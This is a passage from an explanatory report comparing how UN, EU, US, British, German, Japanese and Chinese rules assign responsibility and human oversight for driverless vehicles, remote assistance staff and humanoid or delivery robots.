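### Duties towards the person inside

The UN rules also protect the people who use these vehicles. In the January draft, a system had to tell the user immediately whether an attempt to switch it on had succeeded. A system that relied on a fallback user had to keep checking that the user was awake and correctly seated. The Alliance supported this in principle but asked for definitions, and warned that gaze-tracking cameras could conflict with state privacy laws.

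The rules for handing control back to the user already need fixing. In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the ETSC proposed amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. One problem is that the adopted text could be read as requiring a car to begin handing over control whenever a user asks. A sleepy passenger in a Level 4 car might press the button and be given control on a motorway at 130 km/h. The amendments would let a Level 4 car begin the handover only if it had assessed the passenger as available to drive.

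The same countries want the system to reduce its steering and braking gradually as the person takes over, and to let it increase them again if the car responds unsafely. If too little time remains for a safe handover, the car would have to stop itself. These changes would protect Ana if she seized the wheel too soon and steered towards a lorry. They would also let the system override her for a few seconds while she was trying to drive. That seems acceptable during a handover, when she may not yet know what is around her, but it would need a firm limit so that a faulty system could not keep her from steering away from danger.

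### Two treaties and one starting date

The UN forum voted twice because countries belong to two treaties. Under a 1958 agreement, a vehicle that one member has approved can be sold in the others without further checks. The agreement has 62 parties, including Japan, Britain and the EU countries. More than half of them voted, all in favor of the rules, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China are outside that agreement but belong to one from 1998, which sets shared rules without requiring members to accept each other's approvals. Thirteen countries voted for the rules under the 1998 agreement.

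Reports disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date about one month after the vote, while a UN official told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by CTV News, that he expected January 2027. The later date is right for Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) issued a notice on 30 July that gives governments six months, until 30 January 2027, to object. The regulation will then count as adopted and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties object. That would take 13 objections, which is improbable after a unanimous vote. UN News may have meant the date of the notice, which went out about a month after the vote.

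The global technical regulation has no comparable starting date for carmakers. The vote established the regulation, but each country in the 1998 agreement must then begin its own process for adopting all or part of it. A country that finds it cannot do so sends the UN forum a written explanation, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not write the text into its own rules. Even where Regulation 185 applies, a country's traffic law may still prohibit an approved vehicle from driving with no one on board.

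### What the first UN version leaves out

The drafting group lists remote assistance, external displays and connectivity among the matters the first version does not address, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Remote assistance is a large omission for robotaxis, because a company could meet every detailed requirement for the car and still employ too few people to assist it.

In October 2026 the UK proposed sorting remote support into four groups: remote assistance and remote driving, in their usual senses; remote fleet management, which means observing vehicles; and remote termination, which means disabling a driving feature until somebody allows it again. The UK suggested agreeing on these terms first and perhaps adding requirements later, including one for how a car must behave when expected remote support does not arrive. Such a requirement would apply to the taxi at the fire and might, for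 example, require it to move out of a fire engine's way while it waits, if its sensors show that it can do so safely.

The group's new mandate calls for draft amendments by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Another group has drafted a separate regulation on the marker lamps that show when a car is driving itself. The European Commission and the Netherlands have reservations about making the lamps turquoise.

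The adopted text also has internal gaps. A UK paper from September found requirements for which Regulation 185 gives no specific method of assessment, and assessments with no matching requirement. The group has also put off deciding what to do when a car stops itself somewhere that contributes to a later collision. Another UK paper considers approving driving systems separately from vehicles. Suppliers would then not need a new assessment for every model, but the paper warns that legal responsibility could become unclear. In the junction case, the software's supplier and the carmaker could each blame the other for the missed gesture.

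### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA intervenes only after the vehicles go on sale. The standards cover things like brakes, lights and crash protection, and none measures how well an automated system drives. A company can therefore install driverless software in a car that otherwise complies and use it without federal permission, although a state may require a permit.

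Consumer Reports warns that without independent review, a safety case would become paperwork, with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its system is safe enough. The Alliance replies that NHTSA has no legal power to approve vehicles in advance and that no authority anywhere can yet assess a safety case in the depth the UN rules call for. It proposes that NHTSA audit the documents instead. It also fears that a company's opponents in lawsuits would obtain its frank internal analyses and use them as admissions.

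Expert reviewers are scarce, and a slow review could delay a car that would have saved lives. But regulators who cannot understand a safety case before cars go on sale will have the same trouble after a crash. The school bus incidents in Austin show the danger of waiting to act, since a Waymo passed another bus even after the recall. A reviewer might not have predicted the fault, but could have asked for evidence on school buses before the cars drove near children.

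NHTSA is updating its guidance for automated vehicles. On 31 July 2026 it opened a docket, a public file for comments, and it plans to publish draft chapters one at a time. The chapters may cover safety cases, remote assistance, post-crash behaviour and compliance with the laws of several states, according to GlobalAutoRegs. NHTSA presents the update as part of the automated vehicle framework it announced in April 2025. The guidance will be voluntary, but a court or state regulator might use it to judge whether a company acted reasonably.

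The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill Representative Bob Latta introduced in Congress in February 2026, would go further, expanding NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aiming to replace differing state rules with a federal framework, Sidley reports. Consumer Reports wants any federal law to leave states and cities their power over local roads. The binding American rules on remote staff and emergency crews come from the states. If Congress displaced those rules while NHTSA had only voluntary guidance, a police officer dealing with a self-driving car at a junction could lose what leverage she has.

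### Cars without a steering wheel

Many vehicle standards are based on the unstated assumption that a human will drive. The American standard for car brakes, for instance, requires a foot control, which makes no sense in a robotaxi with no driver's seat. Removing manual controls saves space and stops passengers from interfering, but it takes away the simplest way for a police officer or firefighter to move a stranded car.

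Alongside the new rules, the UN forum amended about 90 existing regulations so that they also apply to automated vehicles, including those without traditional controls, UN News reports.

The United States is updating its vehicle standards one at a time. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes a research project that examined how 81 federal standards apply to unusual designs, particularly those with automated driving. In March 2026 NHTSA (2026) turned to modernising Standard No. 102, which covers gear positions and how a car shows them to its driver. Until the standards change, a company whose vehicle does not meet one needs an exemption. A general exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. In August 2025 NHTSA gave Zoox a narrower exemption to demonstrate its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals.

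Consumer Reports wants such exemptions to stay limited and argues that a finding of overall safety should not replace compliance with specific standards. A steering wheel nobody uses does not make a robotaxi safer in normal traffic, but it could let someone move the car when it has stopped in the wrong place. For cars without one, regulators could reasonably require another way to move them, such as a low-speed control that emergency crews can unlock.

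### Which human must be reachable

Germany has the most detailed legal description of this person. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving defines the technical supervisor as an individual who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it. If a fallen tree blocks the lane and the car could pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must stop safely, propose a way round and give the supervisor the information she needs to judge it. She does not have to watch the car continuously, but she must respond when it signals. If it has stopped in a minimal risk condition, she must contact the passengers immediately and take any steps that traffic safety requires. Regulations from 2022 also require a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. That may help her understand a fault, but it probably does not prepare her to interpret a police officer's gestures. A separate German regulation,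 in force on a trial basis since December 2025, covers remote driving.

Japan has required a similar supervisor since April 2023. A company that wants to run vehicles with no driver needs a permit from the local public safety commission, and must appoint someone to ride in the vehicle or monitor it from elsewhere. The supervisor does not drive, but carries out duties that the law once gave to drivers and that software cannot perform, such as calling the emergency services after a crash. If the supervisor works remotely, the company must also be able to send somebody to the scene. That person can deal with problems such as a broken axle, which a remote supervisor cannot fix however quickly she responds.

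A Chinese transport ministry guide from December 2023 allows fully driverless taxis to rely on remote safety officers, if the city consents, with at least one officer for every three vehicles. At that ratio, a fleet of 3,000 cars would need 1,000 officers on duty, compared with Waymo's 70 assistants. A fixed ratio is easy to check, but it doesn't vary with how often the cars need help, and it gives a company less reason to reduce requests for help. A limit on waiting times would protect the police officer at the junction more directly.

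China has also permitted Level 3 only for particular models on designated roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the country's representative told the UN group in January that a national regulation was building on the UN draft with additional, more detailed provisions.

The EU's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles. As adopted, it allows for a remote intervention operator but does not let that person drive, so the vehicle's own system must keep driving. Britain's licensed operators will also have to oversee their vehicles, but the detailed licensing rules are still to come.

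California has long required a communication link between a driverless test vehicle and a remote operator. Since July 2026, state law has also required companies to staff a dedicated telephone line for emergency crews and to fit a device that lets officials near the car talk to a remote worker. Officials can also tell a company by message to keep its vehicles out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet accordingly within two minutes. Such a message would have helped at the fire if the first crew had sent it before the taxi arrived, but it is less useful to a lone officer who has just stepped into the road.

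The same law lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it to the DMV. The DMV can then restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit. Unlike an ordinary traffic ticket, the notice carries no fixed fine, so its effect depends on how the DMV responds. The freeway ban on Waymo suggests that the agency is willing to act. In Texas, police can cite the owner of the driving system, and the state can withdraw its authorisation for driverless commercial service.

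No federal rule sets qualifications, locations or response times for remote workers. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA in March to open an investigation after finding that all of these varied between companies. Consumer Reports suggests the more modest step of requiring crash reports to state whether anyone gave remote assistance or drove the car remotely, and how far the fleet travelled. Regulators could use these figures to begin to learn whether late or mistaken answers from remote workers cause crashes.

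Ships and drones offer two other models. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has drafted a code for autonomous cargo ships that makes a human master responsible for every ship, however automated. The master may work ashore but must be able to intervene, and only one master can be in charge of a ship at a time. The agency planned to adopt the code as voluntary guidance in May 2026 and to make a binding version effective in 2032. For drones that fly beyond their operator's sight, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed in August 2025 to make an organisation responsible instead of an individual pilot. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, while flight coordinators would monitor the flights and intervene where the system allowed. The master would therefore be the first to answer for a ship that ignored the coastguard, whereas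 the company and its supervisor would be the first to answer for a drone that ignored an instruction to land. Robotaxi law mostly resembles the drone proposal, which makes sense because it would be impractical to put a different person in charge of each car in a large fleet.

### Who answers for the taxi at the fire

The table applies these laws to a taxi with no user-in-charge. It covers regulatory duties, not compensation.

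| Law | Driving past the officer | The late answer |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | The manufacturer, to the authority that approved the car | No specific duty yet |
| Britain, once the Act is fully in force | The authorised self-driving entity | The licensed operator |
| Germany | The manufacturer for the system's design | The technical supervisor and the keeper who appointed her |
| Japan | The permit holder | The permit holder and its supervisor |
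| Shenzhen | The owner or manager | The owner or manager |
| California | The manufacturer, through a police notice | The manufacturer, if it broke its duties to emergency crews |
| Texas | The owner of the driving system | The same company, under its state authorisation |

British law separates the two failures most clearly. The regulator can require the authorised company to correct the software if the car misread the gesture, and can act against the operator if the assistant was overloaded. The company and the operator will often be the same firm. If they are different firms, the operator may say it based its staffing on the developer's estimate of how often the cars would request help. The regulator would then need to see that estimate, which is one reason to require companies to record and share their request rates.

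Because the German and Japanese laws name an individual, an officer or investigator can ask a particular person what she knew and did, and that person is supposed to understand the system. This is close to the tracing condition for meaningful human control. But if the supervisor answered late because her employer had given her sixty cars, she could become the moral crumple zone that Elish describes. A fair investigation would look at how many requests were waiting and who set the staffing level before considering her reaction time.

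British law places most of the responsibility on companies, but individuals still bear some. Withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information can be a crime, with heavier penalties if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. The company must also name an individual who is responsible for that information. In the junction case, a manager who knew that assistants regularly took four minutes to answer but told the regulator that they took ten seconds would face much more serious legal consequences than the assistant.

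Compensation follows different rules. If the taxi had hit the officer, a British insurer would generally pay her first and then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In Germany the keeper is liable without fault, and the law doubles the usual limit for deaths and injuries to €10 million when an automated function caused the harm. A family whose house burned while the fire engine waited would have a harder claim, because they would have to show that the four-minute delay caused their loss. They could learn from the taxi's data recorder how long the taxi stood there, but not how far the fire had spread.

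## What the law and standards require of robots

European authorities approve each type of car before it goes on sale, but most robots don't need this approval. General product law binds their manufacturers, and workplace law binds employers who use them. Both set broad duties, such as protecting people from moving parts, and leave most engineering details to voluntary standards.

Companies often have little choice about following these standards. According to ZDNet Korea, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told a humanoid conference that standards are not law, but that companies have to comply once a customer or regulator demands certification. European law also encourages manufacturers to follow harmonised standards, meaning those the EU has officially listed. If a manufacturer follows one, authorities presume that its machine meets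 the legal requirements the standard covers. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to show by other means that its machine is safe.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a directive from 2006. According to an EU document on the Austrian Parliament's website, the old directive assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. Another question in the document is whether manufacturers can fully assess the risks of machine learning before a product goes on sale.

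Under the regulation, the manufacturer assesses the risks, designs the machine to remove or reduce them, and attaches the CE mark. An outside body must take part if machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. For example, if a humanoid stacks boxes using a vision-language-action model and an ordinary laser scanner stops it when someone approaches, the model does not by itself trigger this requirement. A trained network probably would if the robot relied on it to recognise people and stop. A learned controller that keeps a robot upright during a stop may also trigger the requirement, because people would be in more danger if it failed.

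However, the regulation does not define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning in the warehouse clearly qualifies, but many manufacturers freeze a model after training and could argue that its behaviour no longer evolves. If authorities accepted this argument, many robots with learned safety functions would avoid outside assessment.

Machines with self-evolving behaviour that can operate with varying levels of autonomy have further duties:

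- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.
- Its safety software must allow the recording of data about safety-related decisions, and somebody must keep the data for a year.
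- Where relevant, it must respond to people appropriately, for example by speaking or gesturing, and tell its operators what it is going to do and why.

The first duty is easy to apply to a robot that moves boxes between two conveyors, but much harder to apply to one that someone can tell to "tidy up". The last duty legally requires the robot's behaviour to be understandable, but only operators have to receive the explanation. The regulation defines operators as the people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, which excludes a colleague walking past.

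The regulation also directs designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Level 2 driver assistance depends on this kind of monitoring, but the Machinery Regulation does not cover motor vehicles that fall under the EU's vehicle approval law.

### The supervisory function

The regulation has special rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which can travel and work without constant help from an operator because it performs all its essential safety functions itself. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person check on it remotely and give it a few commands.

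Suppose Ben supervises ten driverless trucks from a warehouse control room. He does not have to watch them continuously. When the supervisory function is active, it must show him completely and accurately how each truck is operating, where it is moving and whether its position is safe. It must also alert him to any unforeseen or dangerous situation, present or approaching, that requires him to intervene.

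Ben can give only three kinds of command:

1. Stop the truck.
2. Start it.
3. Move it to a safe position and a safe state.

The commands may work only when Ben can see the truck's movement and working area, directly or through a device such as a camera, and when the truck's protective devices are working. The truck must still perform its own safety functions, so if he tells it to start while someone is kneeling in front of it, it must stay still. If the supervisory function is not active, the truck must not be able to operate.

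Waymo's remote assistants can draw a path or answer a question about a bus, but Ben has no command for either. He therefore cannot give a truck wrong guidance, as the assistant in Michigan appears to have given the Waymo in Austin. But if a fallen box blocks the aisle, he cannot draw a path around it, and someone may have to go and move it.

Read literally, the wording would also disable Ben's stop command if the camera failed, just when he could no longer see whether the truck was heading towards a colleague. The supervisory function would presumably stop being active without the camera, so the truck would have to stop by itself. The regulation would be safer if it let a supervisor stop a machine without seeing it but still required him to see it before restarting it.

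A worker who steers a machine remotely is a driver under the regulation and has more freedom than Ben, but the machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a safety-related fault, or if an expected confirmation signal does not arrive in time. This rule suits a wheeled robot better than a two-legged one, which may need several steps to stop.

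The supervisory rule does not limit how many machines Ben may supervise, and it does not require him to have a qualification. But German law requires people who supervise driverless cars to have a technical qualification.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

*Article 14* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires designers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Under the article, the people in charge must be able to interpret a system's output, override it, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

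The original act covered robots in two ways. An AI system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a machine, or was itself the machine, and product law required an outside body to assess it. It could also be high-risk because of its use, such as monitoring and evaluating workers' performance.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also stops Article 14 from applying directly to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

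*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European rules on workplace risks, says the aim is to reorganise the duties, not remove them. It cautions that the outcome depends on what the Commission writes. The Commission must carry over the AI Act's requirements on human oversight, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring and incident reports. The list does not include Article 26, which requires an organisation using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A manufacturer might therefore have to provide a stop control without any AI-specific rule requiring a warehouse to have somebody competent to use it. Ordinary workplace law would still require the employer to train its staff.

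The Omnibus also redefined "safety component". Its introduction says that AI intended only for automation or convenience has no safety function, but the definition still includes any component whose malfunction endangers people. A model that moves a humanoid's arms could fit both descriptions. The AI Act continues to apply in full to high-risk uses, so if the same robot also rated workers' speed, Article 14 would cover that function directly.

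### Three standards that do not quite fit

Standards bodies wrote the main robot safety standards for particular kinds of machine.

| Standard | What it covers | Why a humanoid fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025 edition) | Industrial robots and the workspaces built around them | It is mainly about arms on a stable base |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless trucks in warehouses and factories | A truck does not fall over when it brakes, and seldom has hands |
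| ISO 13482 | Personal care and other service robots, such as household helpers | It is not meant for factory work |

ISO 10218 has one part for the company that makes the robot and another for the company that installs it. The 2025 edition includes guidance on people and robots working together, previously published in a separate document. It treats collaboration as a property of the whole job, because an arm that moves gently may still be dangerous if it is holding a knife.

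A humanoid robot in a warehouse handles objects like an industrial arm and travels like a driverless truck. If it also helps customers, it resembles a service robot. Its maker can borrow from the standards for all three kinds of machine, but none of them was written for a two-legged robot that falls when it loses power.

### The project on balancing robots

In May 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) approved a project, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. By early 2026, more than 120 experts from 17 countries had joined and had met in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul. They hope to publish the standard around May 2028, a 36-month schedule that Franklin called fast.

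The standard will cover industrial mobile robots that need power to stay balanced, including four-legged ones. The experts decided not to define "humanoid", because robots vary too much in their numbers of arms, legs and wheels. Focusing on balance makes sense, since a robot dog can fall on someone's foot and a humanoid torso on a heavy wheeled base probably won't. But the standard is for industrial robots, so it will not determine what is safe in a home.

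Even if shipments stay at their level in the first half of 2026, companies will ship another 70,000 to 80,000 humanoids before the standard appears in 2028. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the research dealt with physical safety, with less on standards or cybersecurity.

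### The United States and China

The United States has no equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules about guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance, and on employers' "general duty" to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. Voluntary standards can help OSHA show that the industry knew about a hazard and had a practical way to reduce it. The duty falls on the employer, who may understand a robot whose behaviour is learned much less well than its maker does.

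China has both mandatory and recommended national standards, and its standards for humanoids are so far mostly recommended. In early 2026, a committee under the industry ministry released a framework for standards on humanoids and other robots with AI. It covers computing, limbs and other parts, complete machines, applications, safety and ethics. The framework is much broader than ISO's safety project and also serves an industrial purpose, since shared specifications for parts make robots cheaper to build. Guidelines issued in Shanghai in 2024 say that humanoids should not threaten human safety and should protect human dignity, which are reasonable aims but not ones an engineer can test a robot against.

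### Delivery robots on the pavement

Local and national rules for delivery robots tend to be more concrete, with limits on speed, weight or where the robots may go. Virginia's 2017 law allowed robots of up to 50 pounds (23 kg) without cargo to travel at 10 mph. Pennsylvania's 2020 law allowed 550 pounds (250 kg) and 12 mph on pavements. The energy of a moving robot is

*½ × mass × speed²*

which gives about 230 joules at Virginia's limits and 3,600 at Pennsylvania's, or 16 times as much.

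San Francisco set stricter rules in 2017, allowing only a few robots, keeping them away from busy pavements and requiring a person to stay within 30 feet (9 metres). Toronto banned robots from pavements in 2021. Japan has allowed remotely operated delivery robots since April 2023, at no more than 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace. Companies there must notify the local public safety commission before they start.

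A chaperone can stop a robot or lift it out of a wheelchair user's way, but paying someone to walk beside every robot removes most of the savings. A low speed limit protects pedestrians without this cost, although a stationary robot can still block a narrow pavement.

In the EU, a slow delivery robot will probably count as autonomous mobile machinery. Since nobody can fence off a pavement, the robot will need to detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles that could create a danger. Its supervisor will be able to give only the three commands. The workers who set waypoints every few seconds for Kiwibot's robots in Berkeley did more than those commands allow, so under EU rules the company might have to treat them as drivers.

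### One humanoid in three places

Suppose a humanoid robot starts work in a fenced factory cell in the EU in 2027, then moves to an open warehouse and finally to someone's home.

| Place | Main legal duties | Who supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced cell | The manufacturer must make the robot safe under the Machinery Regulation, and the employer must train workers | A trained worker at the factory |
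| Open warehouse | The same, but the robot must now detect people and obstacles | A supervisor on site or in a control room |
| Home | Either the Machinery Regulation, or radio equipment and general product safety law | Unclear, perhaps the owner or the robot company |

The cell's fence and gate switch protect people. ISO 10218 is a useful guide to building the cell, although it does not fully cover robots that might fall. The law requires a machine to be stable enough not to fall, which is awkward for a humanoid because the suggested remedy is to anchor it. Where current technology cannot achieve one of the regulation's aims, manufacturers must get as close to it as possible.

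In the warehouse, the robot has to detect people. It can do this with its own cameras or with sensors around the building. Mint reports that Fort Robotics, a Philadelphia company, makes controllers that combine information from several sources, including a person's location and posture. If the safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning, an outside body has to assess it.

The warehouse could also take on new legal duties. If it removes the fence in a way the manufacturer had not planned for, and has to alter the safety controls to add a people detector, the change could count as a "substantial modification". The warehouse would then legally become the manufacturer and be responsible for assessing the modified robot's risks. It would need to understand the robot well enough to do this.

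The law for home robots depends on whether the robot counts as a household appliance. The Machinery Regulation excludes domestic appliances covered by EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, so they do not need a supervisory function. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly an appliance, but a humanoid that can also lift boxes is harder to classify. The Omnibus exempted machinery from Article 14 but not radio equipment, so the oversight rules could apply directly to a home robot from August 2028. They would apply only if the robot's AI were a safety component and the law required an outside assessment, which it often doesn't for radio equipment.

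If the robot counts as machinery, a supervisor may need to see the area where it works, including the family's kitchen. The owner could supervise by phone, but would have to notice alerts and know when to restart the robot. A company employee might do this better, but the family would lose some privacy.

In the United States, OSHA's rules would cover the factory and the warehouse. If a family bought the robot for private use, the main regulator would be the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which does not approve robots before sale and generally acts after a product proves dangerous.

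### Should the rules wait for the standards?

Industry groups want more time. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint request from European industry, warns that people may interpret and apply some of the Machinery Regulation's requirements inconsistently because these must fit with other new laws. A manufacturer could spend heavily on a design and then have to change it when the standard is published. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from a technology industry association, argues for regulating AI through the laws for each kind of product, including machinery and radio equipment. EU lawmakers agreed to do this for machinery and gave late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk AI rules.

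European trade unions oppose delaying the machinery rules on cybersecurity and AI. According to IBF Solutions, they argue that the dangers of remote access to machines are not new, and that companies that have done nothing since the EU announced the requirements would not use extra time to prepare. Their argument may be unfair to small firms waiting for clear instructions, but another delay would also penalise companies that have already paid to comply.

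Under the Machinery Regulation, the Commission can subject a category of machine to the stricter assessment procedure if it presents a serious risk and no harmonised standard covers it. Manufacturers remain responsible until a standard exists. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to assess risks using current technical standards and, to avoid liability, to consider the latest science and technology too.

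The Commission can also write its own technical rules. The European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus IV)* describes a proposal that would let it adopt "common specifications" if no harmonised standard exists or if standards bodies miss their deadline. The Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) lists the Machinery Regulation among the laws the proposal would amend. Common specifications would give manufacturers definite rules to follow, but the Commission would need the same scarce experts who are working on the standards.

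The case for waiting is strongest for rules that need an agreed test, such as a rule on how often a humanoid must stop without falling, and much weaker for duties that companies can already carry out, such as recording safety decisions or giving a supervisor a clear view of the robot. Until a test exists, regulators can restrict where a robot works. Agility's humanoids already do useful work inside a Plexiglas cage. This restriction won't work for household robots, because people won't buy one that has to stay in a cage.
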